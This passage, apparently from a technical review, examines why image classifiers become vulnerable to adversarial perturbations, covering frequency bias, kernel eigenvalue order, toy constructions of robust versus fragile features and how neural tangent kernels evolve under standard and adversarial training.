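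Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the positions of all waves outside the chosen band, so that only that band was informative. Networks trained to prefer the lowest frequencies became modestly more robust at best, although their reliance on image frequencies changed far more than it had with brain guidance. Networks trained to prefer the middle band became less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Shao and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' shift in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of whatever makes them robust.

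In Shao and colleagues' ImageNet networks, attack energy rose towards high frequencies, which seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues. Part of the difference may arise because Shao and colleagues added up the energy of all waves at each frequency, and a picture has more distinct waves at higher frequencies. A perturbation spread evenly over all waves would therefore also produce a rising curve.

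### Measuring function frequency in image classifiers

None of these experiments measures the frequency of the function the classifier learns. A full Fourier analysis of that function is impractical when the inputs are images, so Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used two substitutes in *Spectral Bias in Practice*.

The first extends an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, who added waves to the labels of two digit classes. For ten classes, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took a share $S(x)$ of the label's weight away from the true class and spread it evenly over all the classes, where

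$$S(x)=\alpha\big(1+\sin(2\pi f(\|x\|-m))\big).$$

Here $m$ is the average length of a training picture, $f$ is the function frequency of the wave and $\alpha$ sets its size. The network has learned the wave if its outputs on new pictures match the altered labels better than the true labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 fitted waves of low $f$ almost immediately, but did not fit waves of sufficiently high $f$ within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted high frequencies more easily.

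The second method leaves training unchanged. It blends one test picture into another in 50 to 100 small steps, records the network's output at each step and calculates how much of the output's variation is rapid. On CIFAR-10, the function frequency between pictures of different classes rose during training, while the frequency between pictures of the same class fell. On ImageNet, the frequency between different classes also rose, but whether the frequency within a class fell depended on the type of network.

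Training therefore does not make a classifier's output vary faster everywhere. This doesn't contradict the fall in robust accuracy, because an attacker doesn't have to move an image towards another photograph. A network can become smoother along the path between two photographs of cars and steeper in a direction that doesn't connect any two photographs. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues left adversarially trained networks to future work.

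Their most useful experiment for connecting the two frequencies uses a wave that runs in a chosen direction:

$$S(x)=\alpha\big(1+\sin(2\pi f\, x\cdot F_k)\big).$$

The pattern $F_k$ is a diagonal wave across the picture, scaled to length 1, with image frequency $k$. The experiment held the function frequency at $f=0.038$ and varied only $k$. The network learned the label wave most easily when $k$ was low but not zero. So at the same function frequency, the network learned a function of a coarse pattern more easily than a function of a fine one.

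They offer three possible reasons: photographs may provide more samples along coarse directions, in line with the density rule of Basri and colleagues; fine patterns are weaker in photographs; and convolutional networks may favour coarse patterns whatever the data. The experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons. Photographs also vary more along coarse directions, so a wave with the same $f$ oscillates more times across the data there.

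### Both frequencies in one model

*Models Out of Line* combined the two ideas in 2022 by measuring how fast a classifier's output changes along paths that alter only the strength or position of the waves in a picture. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, applied a similar method to CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. They blended one picture into another within a single band of image frequencies and measured how much the output varied along the way. Their measure of simplicity bias is the variation for the low band divided by the variation for the high band.

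They changed this ratio by smoothing the activation function of a ResNet-50 or scaling the normalisation layers of a vision transformer, then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. MI-FGSM is a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum, and both attacks use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

| Model and setting | Low/high ratio | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
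| ResNet-50, ordinary ReLU | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-50, smoothed | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% | 17.7% |
| Transformer, large scale | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Transformer, small scale | 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% | 13.5% |

Within each design, the model with the stronger preference for coarse patterns was less robust. In the ResNet-50, the variation for the high band fell by a third while that for the low band hardly changed, yet the attacks succeeded more often.

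The attack results should be treated cautiously because a basic multi-step version of FGSM left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 88.3% accuracy, while single-step FGSM reduced it to 53.9%. A properly tuned multi-step attack should not be so much weaker than a single-step one, so some of the attacks probably had poor settings. A smoother activation function might also give attackers more useful gradients without making the classifier more fragile.

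Chang and colleagues also followed the ordinary ResNet-50 through ten epochs of further training. Its sensitivity to middle and high image frequencies fell and then rose. The late rise resembles the proposed order of learning, but this training started from a model pretrained on a very large collection of images, not from random weights.

### Where image frequency enters the eigenvector argument

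The kernel's eigenvalues depend on both function frequency and the data, and image frequency affects them through the data. In photographs, the typical strength of a wave is roughly proportional to one over its image frequency. If the pictures' statistics are the same at every position, these waves are also the principal components. A wave with ten cycles across the picture is then a tenth as strong as one with a single cycle, so its eigenvalue under the linear kernel is a hundredth as large. Gradient descent takes 100 times as long to fit it, and an ℓ2 attack a tenth as large can flip its sign.

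Both features are linear, so function frequency does not distinguish them. Image frequency partly determines the order in which networks learn such features, which the theory of evenly spread data leaves open. The results of the directional experiment by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues match this ordering, with one exception. Average brightness has an image frequency of zero and varies greatly between photographs, so under the linear rule networks should learn functions of it most readily, but they did better with slightly finer patterns.

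*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) gives further support from outside the kernel regime. In a convolutional network without nonlinearities, a filter's strength at a given image frequency grows faster when the main patterns that distinguish the class averages contain more of that frequency. The network learns these patterns in stages. He and colleagues explain that low frequencies usually dominate in photographs, but that a network could learn high frequencies first from a data set with different statistics.

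Convolutional kernels weaken the link because the location of a pattern also matters for them. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2022) proves that, for networks with non-overlapping patches, the functions with the largest eigenvalues are low-degree polynomials of small patches. One such function is the contrast between two adjacent pixels, which is fine detail in the picture. Geifman and colleagues likewise conclude that convolutional networks learn high-frequency functions more efficiently than fully connected networks do if the functions depend on a small area. In *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021), the order of learning depends on the sum of two indices, one for the polynomial degree and one for the distance between the pixels that interact.

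Yin and colleagues, Maiya and colleagues, and Gavrikov and Keuper studied finished networks and did not calculate kernel eigenvectors. Their results suggest that fine detail can be useful but fragile, especially on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that training fits it late. Shao and colleagues found that training on coarse patterns did not make networks much more robust. This counts against image frequency as the main cause of fragility, but not against the eigenvalue explanation, because a function of coarse patterns can still be steep. For the same reason, the differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are a problem only for an account that equates fragile features with fine detail. Under the eigenvector account, the fragile patterns should change with the data, but nobody in these studies checked whether the patterns that attackers exploit on each data set are the ones with small eigenvalues.

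## When training learns the fragile features first

Whether large eigenvalues go with robust features depends on the data and the attack, and it is easy to construct data for which they don't. Tsipras and colleagues describe such a data set in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They designed it for the debate about fully trained classifiers, but its eigenvectors also determine the order in which a linear classifier learns features.

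### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number in each input, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ numbers are weak features, normally distributed with mean $2y/\sqrt d$ and variance 1. If $d$ is 10,000, this mean is 0.02 in size, so a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But their scaled sum, $s=(x_2+\dots+x_{d+1})/\sqrt d$, has mean $2y$ and variance 1, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

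Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to $4/\sqrt d$, or 0.04 in this example. That is far too little to change the sign of $x_1$, so $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy. But the attacker can push all the weak features against the label at once, which shifts $s$ by 4 and moves its mean from $2y$ to $-2y$. The accuracy of $s$ falls to 2.3%.

The eigenvectors show which of the two a linear classifier fits first. The second moment of $s$ is $1+2^2=5$, that of $x_1$ is 1, and the average of their product is $0.9\times2=1.8$. The relevant part of the covariance matrix is therefore

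$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1.8\\1.8&5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 5.69 and 0.31. The other $d-1$ directions contrast weak features with one another. They have eigenvalue 1 and contain no information about the label.

The top eigenvector is $0.36\,x_1+0.93\,s$, so 87% of its squared length lies along the weak features. Used as a classifier, it correctly labels 98.9% of clean inputs and about 5% of attacked ones. The eigenvector made up mostly of the robust feature, $0.93\,x_1-0.36\,s$, has the smallest eigenvalue.

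The table shows a linear classifier during training on unlimited data, with weights that start at zero, a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 1. We assume that $d$ is large enough for the attacker's effect on $x_1$ to be negligible.

| Time | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $s$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 99.0% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 99.1% | 7% |
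| 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 99.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 99.0% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 97.5% | 48% |
| End | 0.51 | 0.22 | 96.8% | 61% |

Robust accuracy rises during training, and after $t=1$ clean accuracy falls. This is the reverse of the earlier example with two features of different variance. Squared error penalises outputs that overshoot or undershoot ±1. Since $x_1$ is always exactly ±1 while $s$ varies widely, later training moves weight from $s$ to $x_1$.

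The size of the rise depends on the loss and on the strength of the weak features. Cross-entropy training ends at the best possible classifier, $2.94\,x_1+4\,s$, which has 99.2% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, ends with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy if the weak features have means of at least $4/\sqrt d$ and the attacker's budget is at least twice the mean.

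They also prove that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy in this setting, because a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. The last row of the table reaches this limit, since its clean error is 3.2% and 19 × 3.2% is 61%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. When $x_1$ happens to be wrong for an input with $y=1$, only the weak features indicate the true class, and after the attack they point to the other class too. A classifier that changes its answer is then following all the evidence in the input. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) adds that close pairs of images from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets it measured, and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image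 classification. Both objections concern whether a robust and accurate classifier exists, and neither affects the order of the eigenvalues.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST. A linear classifier trained without attacks was robust if it used only the pixels that correlate relatively well with the label, and adding less correlated pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. But they sorted the pixels by correlation, which doesn't determine when training fits a pixel.

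### Strong but sparse, weak but dense

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li prove that standard training finds a fragile classifier on data for which robust and accurate classifiers exist. Each of their images consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern that identifies the class, like the ears of a cat. Many others contain a different pattern for the same class, so weak that it looks like noise. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is large enough to replace the weak pattern in every patch with another class's weak pattern, but too small to erase the strong pattern.

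The network has two layers and applies the same filters to every patch. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU that grows as the cube of its input near zero. Let $A$ be a filter's weight on the strong pattern and $B$ its weight on the weak one, and let $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ be the strengths of the patterns in patch $p$. Early in training, while the weights are small, they grow at rates proportional to

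$$A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3\qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_p\beta_p^3 .$$

In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has strength 2 and fifteen have strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. Each weight grows faster as it gets larger, so even this difference lets $B$ far outgrow $A$. If they start equal, the solution for $B$ reaches infinity when $A$ has grown to only $1/(1-8/15)\approx2.1$ times its initial value. In the network, $B$ leaves the cubic range before then, and the training error soon becomes too small to drive much further growth in $A$.

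Training learns the patterns with the greater total strength first, regardless of robustness. If the strong patch had a strength of 3, the sums would be 27 and 15, and training would learn the robust pattern first. The budget of 1.2 could erase the fifteen weak patterns in either case.

Li and Li prove that, when the weak patterns have by far the larger sum, a network trained long enough classifies nearly all clean test images correctly and nearly all attacked ones wrongly. An attacker doesn't need to know the network, because replacing weak patterns is enough. This result explains why standard training can produce a fragile network, but not why robust accuracy would first rise and then fall, since the network never passes through a robust stage.

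Adversarial training on the same data has two phases. Li and Li compute the attack with a single gradient step whose size is proportional to the gradient. At first the weights are small, so the attacks are weak, and the network learns the fragile pattern much as it would in standard training. As $B$ grows, the attacks become strong enough to cancel the fragile pattern, which then no longer helps reduce the loss. The strong pattern keeps a strength of at least $2-1.2=0.8$, so $A$ continues to grow and overtakes $B$. In the simulation, the switch came near epoch 150. Until then, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

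The first phase may depend on this choice of attack. FGSM and PGD take the sign of the gradient, so they use their full step size even when the weights are small. Under these attacks, the weak patterns might lose their value from the start, and the first phase could be shorter or absent.

Li and Li also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers. To test which features the networks learned, they used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild the images in two sets. They built the first set with an adversarially trained network, to represent robust features, and the second with a standard network, to represent non-robust features. Networks with standard training were more accurate on the second set than on the first. Adversarial training improved accuracy on the first set and limited it on the second.

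The second set is a poor test for non-robust features. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) points out that a standard network also responds to robust features, so images that reproduce its responses contain both kinds. A network could classify these images correctly early in training by using their robust features.

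### Simple features and small margins

Networks can also learn a feature first because it is simple. Spectral bias would normally favour robustness here, because simple functions tend to vary slowly. But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the same preference for simplicity makes networks fragile when they learn only the simplest feature.

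Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to use it as well as possible. In one of their data sets, a single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes. Each of the other 49 coordinates also predicts the label perfectly, but the classes alternate along it in five slabs, so a classifier needs four pieces. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the first coordinate. Shuffling the values of all the slab coordinates among the examples barely changed the networks' outputs, while shuffling the first coordinate reduced performance to chance. This was true even with 249 slab coordinates and 2,000 hidden units.

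Another version of the test used images made by stacking an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy by using the digits and ignoring the photographs. One of the four reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues prove that, on a simplified version with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and noise, a one-hidden-layer network learns weights on the linear coordinate more than $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extends this work with a general definition of simplicity bias for such networks.

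A network that ignores the complex features is less robust to ℓ2 perturbations. To fool a classifier that averages the evidence from all $d$ coordinates, an attacker must alter a fixed share of them, which takes a perturbation whose length grows as $\sqrt d$, whereas a perturbation of constant length can fool a classifier that relies on one coordinate. On the stacked images, a single perturbation that fooled the network on many images used 99.3% of its ℓ2 budget on the digit. Adversarial training increased the margin somewhat, but the networks still ignored the complex features.

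This is consistent with the third claim, which concerns individual features. If all the coordinates cover the same range, points usually lie closer to the other class along a slab coordinate than along the linear one, so the feature that the network learns is probably the most robust one available. The network is fragile because it learns only that feature, and learning the later ones too would make it more robust. Tsilivis and Kempe's account of the late decline assumes that later features make a network less robust.

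Evidence from real models is mixed on whether a preference for simple functions reduces robustness. The fine-tuned CLIP models became more vulnerable to gradient attacks as this preference grew stronger. But when Chang and colleagues attacked the same models using only their output scores, a stronger preference could improve robustness.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two constructions in which a simple classifier is accurate but every robust classifier is more complex. In the first, each of $n$ coordinates is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With $n=10{,}000$, the sum of the coordinates has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.04 shifts the sum by 400 and reduces the classifier's accuracy to 2.3%, the same figures as for $s$ above. But a classifier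 that first rounds every coordinate to ±1 is unaffected by any attack of size less than 1.

The plain sum and the rounded sum are equal on unaltered data. They differ only between the data points, where the plain sum is smooth and the rounded sum jumps. The plain sum is therefore the lower-frequency function, and it is also the fragile one. Slow variation protects a classifier only if the classifier's output is large compared with the total change an attacker can produce by altering all the coordinates.

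Nakkiran's second construction has one coordinate that reveals the label but is small enough for the attacker to erase. The remaining coordinates also determine the label, but through a function that is extremely hard to compute. A standard classifier can use the first coordinate, which Nakkiran calls an "easy but fragile" feature, while a robust classifier has to compute the hard function. The easy feature's small variance gives it a small eigenvalue under a linear kernel, so training would fit it slowly. It would still be the first useful feature that training finds, because nothing learned sooner helps predict the label. Both constructions concern which classifiers exist, and Nakkiran does not analyse training.

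### Many clusters, one perturbation

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) analyses two-layer ReLU networks after both layers have been trained with logistic or exponential loss. The data form $k$ well-separated clusters in $d$ dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other.

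They prove that once the training loss is low enough, continued training leads to a network that classifies new inputs well but can be fooled by an ℓ2 perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The result requires each class to contain a fixed share of the clusters. For the same data, there are robust networks that take a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$ to fool. The gap therefore grows with the number of clusters, and making the network wider doesn't close it.

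The cause is easiest to see by comparing two classifiers on 100 tight clusters with perpendicular centres $\mu_j$ and labels $y_j$, in 10,000 dimensions. The linear classifier $\frac1d\sum_j y_j\,\mu_j\cdot x$ has an output of ±1 at each centre. Its weight vector has length $\sqrt{k/d}=0.1$, so a perturbation of length 10 can bring the output to zero. The robust network has one hidden unit for each cluster,

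$$\sum_j y_j\max\!\Big(\frac{4\,\mu_j\cdot x}{d}-2,\;0\Big).$$

At a centre, only one unit is active, with an output of 2, and the attacker has to move the input a distance of at least 50 to switch that unit off or switch another on. The linear classifier is sensitive to all 100 directions at every input, whereas the robust network is sensitive to just one. Frei and colleagues show that trained networks, although nonlinear, remain sensitive to all the cluster directions. A single perturbation built from the centres therefore works on nearly every input, provided its sign is chosen to suit the input.

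Under a linear kernel, equally large perpendicular clusters all have the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues don't predict that training fits any of them first. The fragility comes from adding up features that are individually hard to change, as in the earlier example of three robust features. The theorem covers only the end of training, so it doesn't establish whether the network was more robust earlier.

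### How far the attack norm reconciles the results

Tsipras and colleagues, Li and Li, and Nakkiran use ℓ∞ attacks, while the theory of robust top eigenvectors is exact only for ℓ2. The table compares the size of the change each attack needs on typical inputs in four of these constructions. "Fragile" and "robust" are relative to the attack used in the original work. For patches, the figures give the size of the change that erases the patterns. The ℓ∞ figures for the clusters assume that every entry of the centres is +1 or −1, with signs that look random.

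| Data | Fragile classifier or feature | Robust alternative | ℓ∞ change, fragile / robust | ℓ2 change, fragile / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, $d=10{,}000$ | Sum of weak features | Strong feature | 0.02 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Li and Li, simulation | Fifteen weak patches | One strong patch | 1 / 2 | 3.9 / 2 |
| Nakkiran, $n=10{,}000$ | Plain sum | Sum after rounding | 0.02 / 1 | 2 / 10 |
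| Frei and colleagues, 100 clusters | Linear classifier | One unit per cluster | 0.13 / 0.5 | 10 / 50 |

Switching to ℓ2 reverses the first two rows, so the features that training learns first are the more robust ones, as the linear rule predicts. The order in the last two rows is the same under both norms because the alternatives differ in how they behave between the data points.

The norm can't be the whole explanation, because Tsilivis and Kempe also used ℓ∞ attacks and found robust features at the top. The difference lies in the data. By the rule for linear features, a pattern covering all $d$ pixel values is safe on a typical input only if its eigenvalue exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ℓ∞ budget. For the data of Tsipras and colleagues, this threshold is 16, but the top eigenvalue is only 5.7.

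For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the threshold is 3.0. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, the total variance is 192. The first 16 principal components hold about 72% of it, an average of 8.6 each, so the largest are well above the threshold. The remaining components average 0.018, far below it. The top components of photographs can therefore be robust features even under ℓ∞, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, two weak features have a correlation of only $4/d$, which is 0.0004 when $d$ is 10,000.

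The same contrast applies to Li and Li's patches, whose patterns are either strong and rare or weak and common. One of Tsilivis and Kempe's top features seemed to represent a photograph's dominant colour, which is both strong and common.

### Different meanings of "feature"

Li and Li define a feature as a pattern in the input, while Tsilivis and Kempe define it as the part of a kernel classifier that belongs to one eigenvector. These definitions don't match in the patch data. Apart from noise, all the images of one class in the simulation contain the same patterns, so a kernel that adds up the evidence from all positions treats them as identical. The vector of labels is then an eigenvector, and the strong and weak patterns both contribute to the same kernel feature. In the kernel regime, training only scales this feature up, so robust accuracy wouldn't change.

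Which of the two patterns the network learns first therefore depends entirely on training outside the kernel regime. So measurements on fixed kernels can't confirm or refute Li and Li's theorem, nor does the theorem contradict them. But the theorem shows that a kernel's eigenvalue order may be the wrong thing to measure in a network that learns its own filters.

However, the learning regime doesn't explain every reversal. The linear classifier in the first example has a fixed kernel throughout training, but its top eigenvector is still fragile under ℓ∞.

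### The order in trained image networks

Benz and colleagues tested the order on a ResNet-18, a network of ordinary size. They altered CIFAR-10 images so that the robust features indicated one class and the non-robust features another. The two kinds of feature then led to different guesses on ordinary test images, which showed which kind the network was using. The share of guesses that followed the robust features rose to about 80% within a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while the share that followed the non-robust features climbed slowly and eventually overtook it. This is the order that Tsilivis and Kempe proposed.

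Benz and colleagues conclude that the network forgets most of the robust features. It may instead keep them while features learned later outweigh them, as the kernel formula would imply. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations. The altered images also favour the robust features at the start of training, since the non-robust ones come from a small perturbation added to an image that already shows the other class.

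The order depended on batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal responses using their average and spread over a batch of images. Without it, the ResNet-18 followed the robust features throughout training. On images in which only the non-robust features predicted the label, the network without normalisation never did better than guessing, while the network with normalisation took about 25 epochs to start learning. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, normalisation raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 92.2% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 from 29.2% to 9.2%.

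*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) argues against any such order, based on how well attacks transfer between networks. Attacks computed on a partly trained network often fool other networks better than attacks computed on the finished one. A common explanation is that the partly trained network relies more on robust features. If so, attacks from a network trained only on non-robust features should keep transferring better as training continues. Instead, for networks trained on either the robust or the non-robust data set of Ilyas and colleagues, attacks transferred best between about epochs 50 and 100 and less well after that.

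Attacks from a network trained on ordinary images gave a similar result. The same epoch of its training produced the attacks that best fooled all four target networks, one trained on robust features and three on non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues link this peak in transfer to the learning rate, because transfer improved suddenly whenever they cut the rate and didn't peak without a cut.

Their results undermine transfer as evidence that networks learn robust features first, but they don't rule out that order. Transfer is an indirect measure of which features a network uses, and it peaks long after the first few epochs, in which Benz and colleagues saw robust features dominate. A network could learn robust features first and still become a worse source of attacks late in training for an unrelated reason.

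Benz and colleagues' early robust phase still conflicts with Li and Li's finding that non-robust features dominate standard training on the same photographs. The robust features still present in Li and Li's second set of images could explain their curves, but their theorem doesn't depend on those images. Whether the theorem applies to photographs depends on the summed cubes of the strong and weak patterns, which neither group measured.

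## How the kernel changes in real networks and under adversarial training

The spectral argument assumes a fixed kernel. In networks with ordinary widths and learning rates, the kernel changes during training, sometimes a great deal. The features that such a network fits late in training may not exist at the start.

### Training with a moving kernel

With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the residual obeys almost the same equation as in the kernel regime. The only difference is that the Gram matrix now depends on time:

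$$\frac{dr_t}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta_t\,r_t .$$

At any moment, gradient descent still removes error fastest along the top eigenvectors of the current kernel. Over longer periods, the simple ordering can break down. If $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the current eigenvectors and eigenvalues, the error along $v_i$ follows

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=-\eta\lambda_i(t)\,c_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\dot v_i\cdot v_j)\,c_j ,$$

where $\dot v_i$ is the rate at which the eigenvector turns.

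If the eigenvectors keep their directions and only the eigenvalues change, the sum is zero. Each component then decays independently, as $c_i(0)\exp\big(-\eta\int_0^t\lambda_i(s)\,ds\big)$, but the order in which training fits the components can change. With $\eta=1$, training takes 230 units of time to fit 90% of a component whose eigenvalue stays at 0.01. If the eigenvalue instead grows as $0.01e^t$, training takes 5.4 units.

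If the eigenvectors turn, error passes from one component to another, so there is no longer a fixed list of features to put in order. The output on a new picture is then an accumulation over all the kernels that the network has had:

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\eta\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,X)\,r_t\,dt .$$

The kernel at each point in training acts only on the error that remains. A kernel that forms after the network has fitted most of the labels therefore adds little to the output, even if its features are robust.

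In adversarial training the pictures change too, so the matrix that governs a step contains the current kernel's values on the current attacked pictures.

### Kernels under standard and adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe turned to adversarial training after finding that the robust features of fixed kernels were not enough for robust classification. They trained a network with six convolutional layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for 200 epochs, once on unaltered images and once using 20-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They kept the learning rate at 0.01 and computed the kernel on the same batch of training images throughout.

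They measured the distance between two kernels as

$$d(\Theta_a,\Theta_b)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_a\Theta_b^\top)}{\|\Theta_a\|_F\,\|\Theta_b\|_F}.$$

This is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change the distance, so it measures rotation but not growth. For growth they used the norm $\|\Theta_t\|_F$. Their measure of concentration on the top 20 eigenvalues is

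$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Squaring gives the large eigenvalues extra weight. In the four-point example, the top two eigenvalues make up 86% of the sum of the eigenvalues but 97% of the sum of their squares.

Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. It rotated faster and further under adversarial training, but almost stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under standard training, it kept growing until late in the run, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. The top 20 eigenvalues held a larger share under adversarial training, and this share remained high. Results on MNIST were similar.

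Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the adversarially trained kernel grows less because a robust classifier should apply a stricter standard for treating two pictures as similar. But a kernel can grow without a change in its features. In a ReLU network with seven layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by 1.5 multiplies the kernel by $1.5^{12}\approx130$ and leaves the network's classifications unchanged. The difference in norm may therefore mostly reflect larger weights.

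The rise in concentration is more relevant to the third claim. Tsilivis and Kempe interpret it as the network learning to depend more on its most robust features. They did not attack the features of these changing kernels one at a time, but assumed that the top features are robust because this tended to be true of fixed kernels. The measurements therefore show that adversarial training puts more weight on the top eigenvectors, but not that those eigenvectors give robust features.

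In one exception, on MNIST, they trained against single-step FGSM attacks instead of PGD, and the concentration fell below its level under standard training. They think this is probably related to catastrophic overfitting. If so, robustness and concentration fell together, which fits their interpretation, but a single case can't establish a general link.

Because the kernel settles early, a fixed kernel might describe the later part of adversarial training. To test this, Tsilivis and Kempe replaced the CIFAR-10 network with its linear approximation, which has a fixed kernel, either at the start of training or after 25 or 50 epochs. Adversarial training continued without collapsing, but progress seemed to stall. The earlier they made the switch, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. The kernel's changes during the first 50 epochs therefore matter for robustness, even though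 most of its rotation happens in the first few.

This timing differs from Li and Li's simulation, in which adversarial training switched to the robust pattern only near epoch 150. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) also objects to studying only the early stage, because the kernel can keep changing. It tracks the kernel after every epoch, measuring it separately on clean and attacked images.

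### Training on a frozen kernel

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, separated the effect of the kernel from the effect of the training that follows. They first trained a ResNet-18 for up to 100 epochs, with or without attacks. They then froze its kernel by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its current weights $\theta_t$, and trained this for another 100 epochs:

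$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x)=f_{\theta_t}(x)+(\theta-\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x).$$

The "centred" version drops the first term, so the classifier starts with an output of zero and the first stage can influence it only through the kernel.

The table gives their results for centred classifiers on CIFAR-10, under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. This is half the usual budget, so the figures can't be compared with most of the robust accuracies above.

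| Source of the frozen kernel | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Standard | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| Untrained network | Adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| Standard training | Standard | 85.06% | 41.41% |
| Standard training | Adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| Adversarial training | Standard | 79.65% | 55.46% |
| Adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50% |
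| None (ordinary adversarial training) | – | 81.58% | 51.77% |

A kernel from adversarial training made the classifier robust even though the second stage of training used only unaltered images. This classifier was slightly more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network that supplied the kernel. Robust accuracy reached 62.09% with a kernel taken after only ten epochs of adversarial training.

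The highest figure, 76.15%, came from adversarial training on a kernel that standard training had produced. Loo and colleagues speculate that it helps to learn which features predict the label before learning to resist attacks, or that training only linear weights avoids some of the instability of adversarial training.

The result most relevant to the order of fitting comes from using standard training in both stages. A ResNet-18 had almost no robust accuracy after standard training, yet a classifier built on its final kernel reached 41.41% robust accuracy. Classifiers built on kernels from early in training had little robustness, and those built on later kernels had more. Loo and colleagues explain that the network has essentially fitted the data by about epoch 30, so its later, more robust kernels contribute little to its output, as the integral above implies.

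In this network, the kernel becomes more robust during standard training, whereas in Tsilivis and Kempe's account, training fits the robust features first. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Loo and colleagues trained each frozen kernel for 100 epochs, long enough to fit fragile features as well as the top ones. An early kernel could have robust top eigenvectors and still produce a fragile classifier by the end of that training.

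Attacks on classifiers built from the untrained network's kernel did not transfer at all to fully trained ResNets, although in the wide two-layer networks, attacks computed from the fixed kernel worked about as well as those computed from the networks themselves. Kernels of untrained networks may therefore be a poor guide to fragility in networks of ordinary size.

The high robust accuracies are open to doubt because Loo and colleagues tested only PGD, and they acknowledge that its strength against frozen-kernel classifiers is unproven. In the 76.15% result, PGD overturned only 10% of the correct answers, compared with 37% for ordinary adversarial training. The 41.41% figure also varied between runs, with an uncertainty of almost ten points.

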